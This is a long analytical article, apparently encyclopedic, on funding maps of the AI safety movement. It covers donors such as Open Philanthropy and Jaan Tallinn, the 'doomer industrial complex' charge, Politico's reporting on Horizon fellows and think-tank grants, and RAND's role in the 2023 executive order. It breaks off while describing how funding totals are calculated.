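# Funding maps of the AI safety movement and the charge of a "doom industrial complex"

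## The funders, the organisations they fund, and the charge against them

A funding map is a chart, list or article that links funders, organisations and people by money, jobs or other recorded ties. Since 2023, journalists and critics have drawn several such maps of the AI safety movement, a loose collection of researchers, think tanks, charities and campaigners who work on severe risks from advanced AI. The maps show a few very rich donors paying for a large share of that work. Many of the people who draw or cite the maps go further, arguing either that the donors have manufactured public fear of AI or that the fear benefits the companies that build it.

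### The main funders

The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, and Good Ventures still funds most of the grants it recommends. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given over $4 billion through it. That figure covers malaria vaccines, factory farming, housing policy and much else, so it doesn't show how much went to AI. The organisation says it began making AI safety grants in 2015. It also advises other donors, who gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and over twice that in the first ten months or so of 2025.

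Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he and other philanthropists finance. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has mapped the movement's funding more persistently than anyone else, and much of what other critics say about its money comes from her work. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026), she credits Tallinn with helping to direct hundreds of millions of dollars to groups concerned with AI.

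The Future of Life Institute receives and gives grants. Tallinn founded it with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Most of its wealth came from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Weiss-Blatt, in a post on X, put the institute's money at $665 million. In an earlier Techdirt article, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she had written that nearly 90% of the institute's funds came from Elon Musk, which can be correct only if Buterin is excluded.

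The FTX Future Fund made grants for less than a year. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The maps still show the defunct fund's grants and Bankman-Fried's name.

These donors fund research at university laboratories and at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. They also fund public advocacy. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, organised the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other grants go to think tanks, programmes that train newcomers to the field, and fellowships that place AI specialists in government. Politico covered the fellowships in *How a billionaire-backed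 network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Occasionally, the donors have funded AI developers. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

Most of these funders have some connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement first emphasised lives saved per dollar, and its standard example was bed nets against malaria. Coefficient Giving still compares causes in this spirit, by how many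 individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money the problem already attracts, and how much additional funding would help.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The movement weighs such risks by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it. Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent every later generation from existing. If those later lives count, even a small cut in the probability of extinction can outweigh a large and certain benefit today. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future should be a top priority. A person can worry about AI without holding that view, because a few per cent chance of extinction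 within the lifetime of people already born would be alarming on almost any moral view.

Only part of the effective altruism movement gives priority to risks from AI. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to start the movement, answers that autumn's attacks on it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He cites the $1.4 billion that donors have given to charities on GiveWell's advice, which GiveWell expects to save 340,000 lives. Singer is right that "effective altruist" is a poor synonym for "person who fears AI", but his figures have no bearing on what the AI grants achieved.

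### From "x-risk machine" to "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In December 2023, Weiss-Blatt described "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" in Techdirt. She calculated that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into it since 2014, and later raised the total to more than $1 billion. She named Open Philanthropy as the main source, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker inside the movement. She has also called the network the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

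The term "industrial complex" comes from President Dwight Eisenhower's farewell address of January 1961, which described a "military-industrial complex" of arms makers and a large standing military. He warned against its gaining "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". On his account, this influence could arise without a conspiracy, because arms makers, officers and legislators all benefit from military contracts and so have a reason to describe the threat as large. Later writers have applied the phrase to prisons, medicine and many other fields, usually to suggest that institutions that depend on a problem will perpetuate it.

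AI safety partly fits the pattern. A nonprofit that exists to prevent human extinction would lose its income if its donors stopped believing in the danger, and its staff have careers to protect. The donors fit less well, because a foundation loses money with each grant, while an arms maker earns money from the contracts it lobbies for. For the pattern to hold for donors too, a critic has to show that they gain in some other way, for instance through shares in AI companies.

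David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the idea its best-known name when he wrote on X in November 2025 of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires. Eisenhower's warning had also covered "unsought" influence, but Sacks's version required intent. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and also "poses some unprecedented risks", and that it funds nonpartisan work to manage them.

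Ten months later the charge became a government campaign. On September 8, 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts about the danger of AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the "online panic" that followed as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also issued loud warnings.

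The administration responded within a week. On September 14 Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had by then left the adviser's post, repeated the phrase about the doomer complex. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Singer quotes an internal White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", presumably a jab at its spending on animal welfare.

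Forlini sees the campaign as an attempt to discredit widespread anxiety about AI, before it leads to legislation, by tying it to a small, easily caricatured group. If so, it had not obviously worked by late September, when 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

### Two charges that can conflict

Sacks and Weiss-Blatt present the donors as ideologues whose success would hurt the AI industry. Sacks argues that America would lose its lead over China. In her October 2026 essay, Weiss-Blatt is more concerned with liberty. Her main evidence is a paper on how governments could enforce a ban on certain AI research, published by MIRI, whose funders include Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Buterin. The paper lists 28 possible verification methods, including polygraphs, sting operations and software that monitors employees.

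Other critics, mostly on the left, think that the alarm serves the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, sets the AI companies beside the cigarette makers of 1953, who met unwelcome science by calling for more research. AI companies, on this account, fill public debate with possible future dangers instead. The comparison is a strange one at first sight, since cigarette makers played down the harm of their product and AI companies play it up. It works only if the companies get something in return, and critics have proposed different things:

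- Attention moves away from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, has data centres and military uses in mind.
- Rules written for dangerous technology keep out competitors. An article in The Nation objected that Altman's proposal, under which only firms able to invest in safety could develop AI, would protect the incumbents. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, likewise sees companies using unproven warnings to restrict smaller rivals. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.
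- Rich people acquire a moral defence of their wealth. That is the complaint of Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, and it concerns the movement's ethics more than its forecasts.

The same fact can count for one charge and against the other. If a group with safety funding backs a licensing bill and the largest AI companies lobby to kill it, that is what Sacks's account predicts, and it counts against the view that licensing is the companies' own scheme. If the companies support the bill, the reverse is true. A critic who would treat either outcome as confirmation is not testing the charge.

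The two charges are not strict opposites, because AI companies have different interests. A licensing regime might burden a start-up and protect OpenAI. A worldwide ban of the kind MIRI wants would stop OpenAI as well, so the claim that alarm serves the leading companies has to be judged proposal by proposal. Sincere warnings can also serve other people's interests. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* allowed that the warners may have reached their conclusions in good faith while others exploited them. Politico's 2023 article already made both complaints, describing a network that was pressing fears of an AI apocalypse on policymakers and "potentially" benefiting top AI companies.

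The people overlap too. Josh Marshall, editor of Talking Points Memo, wrote in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (2026) that effective altruists, longtermists and the related "rationalists" are everywhere, both among those who develop AI and among those who sound the alarm. The money may soon overlap as well. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, expects stock-market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic to release well over $100 billion that shareholders have pledged to philanthropy. It also reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement asking the White House to slow the two companies down. Someone who holds shares in an AI company and campaigns for a slowdown does not fit easily into either story.

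### Five claims and one invented grant

Suppose the Alder Foundation, a safety funder, gives $400,000 over two years to the Harbour Institute, a think tank (both invented). A year later the institute publishes a report urging the government to license the training of large AI models. A senator then puts a licensing clause into a bill. A critic who draws a line from Alder to Harbour to the senator could mean any of five things.

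**Connection.** Alder paid Harbour. An entry in Alder's grants database or in Harbour's accounts settles the matter, and it settles nothing else.

**Dependence.** To show that Harbour could not easily do without Alder, the critic needs to know Harbour's budget. Alder's grant of $200,000 a year is 5% of a $4 million budget and 80% of a $250,000 one. Real organisations differ about as widely. Weiss-Blatt put Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's funds at over 90%, while GiveWell caps the support it takes from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. An organisation depends on a grant less than the share suggests if another donor would step in, and more if the grant pays for its whole AI programme.

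**Coordination** would mean that Harbour acted on a plan it shared with Alder or with Alder's other grantees. If a second grantee recommended licensing in the same month, Alder may have asked both for it, Alder may have chosen both because they already favoured licensing, or both may have been responding to the same hearing in Congress. Budget shares cannot show which of these happened, but emails, planning documents or the terms of the grant could. Weiss-Blatt and her critics disagree about how coordinated the network is. She calls the network she has mapped "a top down one". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that it is "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks claim. In Roytburg's own description, the map shows hundreds of entities with similar language "but not necessarily coordination".

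A critic who alleges **influence** claims that the grant changed something. Harbour might have written the same report with other money, and the senator might have taken the clause from a constituent, a company or a colleague. The critic therefore has to say what would have happened without the grant, and support the answer with evidence such as Harbour's position before Alder paid it, or successive drafts of the bill. Each step needs its own evidence, because the money may have changed the report without the report changing anything in the Senate. Even a campaign with a single plan and a single funder may have no effect.

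**False or insincere warnings.** This charge covers two separate accusations, that Harbour's report is wrong about the danger and that its writers do not believe it. Whether large AI models are dangerous depends on the models, and Alder's money is not direct evidence either way. Adelstein told Fortune that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". Heavy funding can still be a reason to check Harbour's reasoning more carefully, since donors may have paid for the arguments on only one side.

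The best evidence of insincerity is what people say when they are not addressing the public. Weiss-Blatt collected a good deal of such evidence in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, where she accuses the movement's founders of luring donors and recruits with global poverty while caring mainly about AI. Some of the old forum posts she quotes are damaging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for drawing more people into "the actual plot", by which he meant existential risk. Such posts support the charge that people in the movement concealed their priorities, but they also suggest that these people believed in the danger of AI more firmly than they thought it wise to admit. Coxon reported much the same about AI companies in 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the fear is "not a marketing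 stunt" and that executives and senior researchers express it in private but tone it down in the press. This is one former employee's testimony. A memo in which Harbour's director admitted to believing none of the report would be far stronger evidence of insincerity than any map, but it would still leave open whether the models are dangerous.

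## Politico's 2023 investigation of funded fellows and think tanks

On October 13, 2023, while Congress was working on plans to regulate AI, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that it had made large grants to several of the think tanks that advise Washington on AI. Most of these facts match Open Philanthropy's own records, but they support some of Bordelon's conclusions much better than others.

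### The Horizon fellows

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find temporary jobs in policy. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first receive about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000.

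Zwetsloot had the idea while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy hosted the first round. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants at the time and that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon. That seems fair, since it hosted the programme and then paid to launch the independent organisation.

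Bordelon's figure of nearly $3 million for the first cohort also matches the funder's records. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the total as $2,869,940, including some host and programme running costs, and lists 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to executive departments and agencies, and two to Congress.

Fellows in four Senate offices were central to the article. Bordelon reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's top three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Only Heinrich's fellow is on the 2022 list. The others presumably joined in a later round, by which time Horizon was independent and had other donors. Levine would not say how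 much more Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Nobody can trace an individual fellow's pay to Moskovitz and Tuna, but Horizon could hardly have grown as it did without their money. The evidence for 2023 therefore supports the claim that Horizon depended on them as well as being connected to them.

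There is less evidence about what the fellows did. Open Philanthropy said on a web page that they would help with "drafting legislation" and with teaching members of Congress about technology. Photographs show the fellows from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Neither the web page nor the photographs identify a clause of legislation that a fellow wrote.

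The congressional offices gave Bordelon answers of very different value:

- Young's spokesperson said that the senator's fellow specialised in biosecurity, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was mainly helping with a commission on biotechnology.
- An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions.
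- Heinrich's office said that the fellow worked under senior aides and that the senator "is the decider". This is surely true, but an aide who drafts the options can affect a decision without making it.
- Blumenthal's office said that the senator makes independent decisions. It would not say whether the fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was working on the licensing plan.
- Rounds's office did not respond.

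Influence on a specific proposal was most plausible in Blumenthal's office, one of the two offices Bordelon learned the least about.

### The text that disappeared

Zwetsloot and Levine both said that the fellowship did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a programme document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. According to the document, the programme "would consider" people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but it also valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. When Bordelon looked at Horizon's web page about the fellowship in 2023, the language was gone.

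The document shows that the funder's interests played some part in recruitment, but not how much they counted. "Would consider" could mean that applicants with those interests were preferred, or only that they were welcome. Even without a preference, such a notice would tend to attract applicants who already worried about catastrophe, so a cohort could lean towards the funder's views even if nobody had screened for them.

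The deletion may have been innocent, since a newly independent Horizon had little reason to advertise another organisation's interests. But Horizon also had a reason to hide those interests once journalists started asking questions. Reviewers' scoring sheets, or a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants, would be much better evidence than the wording of a web page.

### The rules on outside pay

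Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay fellows in federal agencies and on Capitol Hill. But the act's definition of a federal agency, as printed on govinfo, doesn't name the offices of senators and representatives. It covers executive agencies, the courts and some legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, and lets the Office of Personnel Management add "similar agencies". The rules of the Senate and the House matter more for congressional fellows.

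Money can also move in the other direction under the act. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his post, even though Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's money. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. A map that draws the same line for Buchanan as for a Horizon fellow in the Senate treats two quite different arrangements as the same.

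The Senate does require disclosure. Under a rule in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, the supervisor of anyone who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay must report this to the Ethics Committee at the start, every quarter and at the end. The report has to give the source and amount of the pay. The House has no similar requirement, according to POGO's *Insidious and totally legal way that industry has infiltrated Congress*. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

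The Senate rule concerns the source of the fellow's pay, so a report that names Horizon would appear to satisfy it without disclosing who funds Horizon. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI firms. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying foreign policy staff through a foundation "ostensibly" at arm's length.

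Levine replied that Horizon is separate from Open Philanthropy, but this hardly answers Skaggs, who was complaining about that separation. A better reply is that Open Philanthropy published the names and hosts of the whole first cohort, and Horizon's website has biographies of its fellows, which Bordelon used. People who wanted to hide the programme would have done neither. Skaggs was right, though, that disclosure was incomplete, since both organisations declined to tell a reporter how much of Horizon's later funding came from Open Philanthropy.

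Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, objected more broadly, telling Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest, meaning that someone's money or loyalty could bias how they carry out a duty, whether or not it does. POGO's *Congress still fails to enforce ethics rules for fellows* quotes a Senate rule that keeps fellows away from issues related to the interest of the "company or industry" paying for them. The House manual bars duties that would benefit the sponsor directly or indirectly.

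Open Philanthropy is a foundation, so Stretton's reference to "industry" depends on its links to AI companies, above all Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Levine rejected the idea that the funders or grantees had "pecuniary interests" in mind. Stretton's principle could also apply without the investment if a foundation's strong views about AI policy count as an interest in it, but the principle would then cover many other funders. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pays for congressional fellows, and a scientific society has an obvious interest in research budgets.

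Zwetsloot also said that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. These safeguards make it less likely that anyone gives a fellow instructions. But a fellow can have a conflict of interest without being given instructions, because one who hopes to work in AI policy afterwards knows which foundation pays for many of the jobs.

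### The grants to three think tanks

The largest Open Philanthropy payments that Politico reported went to think tanks. The databases of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures confirm the grants, though some amounts differ.

| Recipient | Date of award | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the think tank |
| CSET | January and August 2021 | $8 million and $38.9 million | General support |
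| Center for a New American Security | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| Center for a New American Security | July 2022 | $5.1 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| RAND | May 2023, according to Politico | $14 million (Politico: $10 million) | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, graduate school, China research centre |

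CSET is the clearest case of dependence. In 2021 it announced that Open Philanthropy was adding $42 million, the figure Bordelon used, bringing its total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. CSET also thanked the Hewlett Foundation and other supporters, but Bordelon's description of it as funded "almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy is accurate enough. A CSET spokesperson replied that the organisation has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Its director had similarly said in 2021 that long-term money freed researchers from short-term project deliverables. Both statements can be true even though CSET would have to shrink drastically if Open Philanthropy stopped funding it.

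Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the page on the 2019 grant, gives an unusually frank account of what the funder wanted. Open Philanthropy hoped for policymakers who had come to worry about accidents and arms races, so it did have a point of view. But it also listed the risk that CSET might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy set up CSET to get AI regulated, at least in 2019.

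The page also shows how a funder that carefully chooses a director who shares its aims has little need to ask for work it agrees with or to edit the reports. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021, and the largest of that year's grants came afterward, in August.

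Open Philanthropy took the same approach at RAND, a much older and larger think tank, after Matheny became its chief executive. It gave the $5.5 million in April 2023 "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion", and made the biosecurity gift on the same terms. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records the further $10.5 million, awarded in the month Bordelon's article appeared. Four more gifts, totaling $16 million, followed in 2024 and 2025.

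RAND relies largely on government contracts, so these sums would not make it dependent on Open Philanthropy as a whole, but they could pay for much of its work on AI. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, said that RAND has strict guidelines to prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Such guidelines can stop a donor from dictating a conclusion, but they do little about the influence a donor has by choosing which leader and which subjects to fund.

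The charge of influence has the least support in the case of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. Bordelon noted that a 2020 grant had gone specifically to the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. He did not give the amount, which was $116,744 according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. A grant of that size for work on AI and security does little to explain why Scharre favoured licensing years later. The $5.1 million listed in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* matters more because it comes to $1.7 million a year, which could sustain a whole research programme. CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources.

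### Alstott's licensing proposal

Bordelon's most revealing discovery was an email from Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND. On April 19, 2023, Alstott wrote to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He wrote that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the contents. Hiday said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not yet final.

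Unlike a grant record, the email shows what a person did. A researcher at an institution funded by Open Philanthropy was privately promoting a specific law to many congressional aides. RAND's explanation for the secrecy may be true, since people do circulate drafts for comment. But Alstott evidently thought the draft was good enough to send to 40 people who might act on it, and the public had no chance to criticise it.

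The link to Open Philanthropy is less certain. Its $5.5 million gift to RAND came in the same month, and Bordelon presents the two events together. A detailed proposal that had reached 40 staffers by April 19 must have taken time to prepare, so it may well have been under way before the gift. Alstott was also, in Bordelon's words, a "well-known effective altruist" who had worked with Matheny in the White House, and he may have wanted licensing regardless of who funded RAND. To show that the grant made a difference, one would need to know whether it paid for Alstott's time, or whether he had worked on licensing before he joined RAND.

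In September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony of Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Bordelon took this as a sign that the testimony had been effective. That may be right, although the word "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

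### RAND and the executive order

In mid-December 2023 Bordelon published a second investigation, on RAND's part in President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI. Section 4 of the order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The main findings appear in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Bordelon had reported that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4 of the order. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The Washington Examiner later recounted that Matheny had told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls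 and a key executive action" due the following week. Matheny may have exaggerated RAND's importance when addressing his own staff, and the spokesperson may have understated it when answering a hostile question, but RAND helped to shape the order even on the spokesperson's account.

Cruz added that the order contained all six of the policy recommendations Alstott had made in his September testimony. Cruz firmly opposed the order, which he saw as a threat to free speech, and his letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. But readers can check his claim about the recommendations by comparing the testimony with the order. A close match would fit Bordelon's account of the drafting. It could also mean that the White House had already settled on these measures and Alstott knew its plans.

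This part of Bordelon's reporting comes closest to showing influence on a government decision. That influence is RAND's, however, and the claim that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND's advice still needs separate evidence. Matheny and Alstott had both come to RAND from the National Security Council and the White House science office. The people drafting the order knew them and would probably have listened to them at any think tank. The April gift may have allowed RAND to do more of this work, but the October gift came too late to pay for much of it.

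Some RAND employees thought the money mattered. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon about a recording of a RAND meeting at which staff had raised concerns about its AI work. Some worried that RAND was now being used to put effective altruist ideas into policy. Their concerns deserve some weight because they knew the institution well, but Bordelon gave no example of anyone changing a finding to suit a donor.

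Bordelon did not think that Open Philanthropy dictated conclusions. As he understood it, the funder often set few conditions beyond the area it wanted a grantee to study. He said that think tanks began to repeat one another as a result, and that sceptics in Washington became reluctant to go on the record criticising the focus on existential risk. Readers could look for the repetition in what think tanks published, but the sceptics' reluctance is hard to check, because a reporter cannot show how many critics there are if they will not speak openly.

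Others who retold the story tended to drop its qualifications. Four days after the October article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had described fellows whose biographies were on a public website, and several offices that denied or played down the fellows' role in AI policy.

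### Other AI problems and the shortage of experts

Two computer scientists made the article's main substantive criticism. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the concern about catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He compared Open Philanthropy's network to one built by the former Google executive Eric Schmidt, with people "planted" in various places.

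Hiday answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Venkatasubramanian replied that Congress can't do both. He thinks it has so little time for technology that it may pass one AI law and then lose interest, in which case every hour spent on extinction takes time from other issues. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, and it would apply equally if no donor were involved. The funding may be one reason why one side got more of Congress's time.

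The grantees were less uniform than these criticisms imply. Levine said that Open Philanthropy funds many people who don't share its concerns about catastrophe, and CSET's spokesperson pointed to its researchers' work on present harms. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy about fellows who had studied the technology infrastructure of African countries and how to audit AI tools for equity. One member of the first cohort helped to run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. These examples show that not every funded post was devoted to existential risk, but they don't disprove Raji's complaint about the overall balance, since a network that worked mostly on catastrophe could still include a few such posts.

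Supporters and critics agreed that Congress accepted such help because it has very few staff who understand AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, says fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. It attributes this to slow, confusing hiring and pay well below that of private companies. Cruz, a critic of Horizon's funders, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

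Zwetsloot said that government offices should have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Until then, a fellow paid by an outside group may be the only expert a senator can get on staff.

The shortage helps to explain the fellowships without assuming a plan to capture Congress, because the offices wanted the people. It also makes influence easier, since an office with no other AI specialists to check a fellow's advice mostly has to trust it. Other programmes, such as TechCongress, also supply technologists, but on a small scale. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces a 2026 group of 15 for the whole of Congress.

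### Horizon since 2023

Horizon has kept growing. Its call for 2027 fellows, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offers junior fellows $78,000, ordinary fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

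The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. These placements are hard to reconcile with a partisan operation, though a network that wanted to influence AI policy would want allies in both parties.

The newspaper was most interested in limits on the export of advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists favour. In its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon mentions work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for top-end chips. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

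On export controls, the funder's wishes and a fellow's duties did overlap, at least at the House committee. But national security hawks support these controls for reasons unrelated to extinction, and a Republican who wants to keep chips from China would support them without a fellow's advice. Horizon told the newspaper that host organisations decide what its fellows work on. A person close to the institute said that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

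Horizon also told the newspaper that it has many donors across the political spectrum. It is difficult to check how much it still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable for 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that people use to give to charities while the managing organisation is listed as the donor. The filings therefore don't show how many people gave the $10.9 million or who they were.

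## How the funding totals are calculated

Nobody publishes an official figure for what donors have spent on AI risk, so anyone who states one has added up separate grants. Published totals for what is supposedly the same movement range from half a billion dollars to $43 billion. People rarely dispute the grants themselves, but they differ on which organisations and which kinds of money to count. Others who repeat the headline figure tend not to mention those choices.

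### From grant records to a total

A mapper starts by choosing records, and funders' own pages give the most detail. Open Philanthropy's grant list has a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date for each award. One run of entries under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes:

- $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, a research organisation
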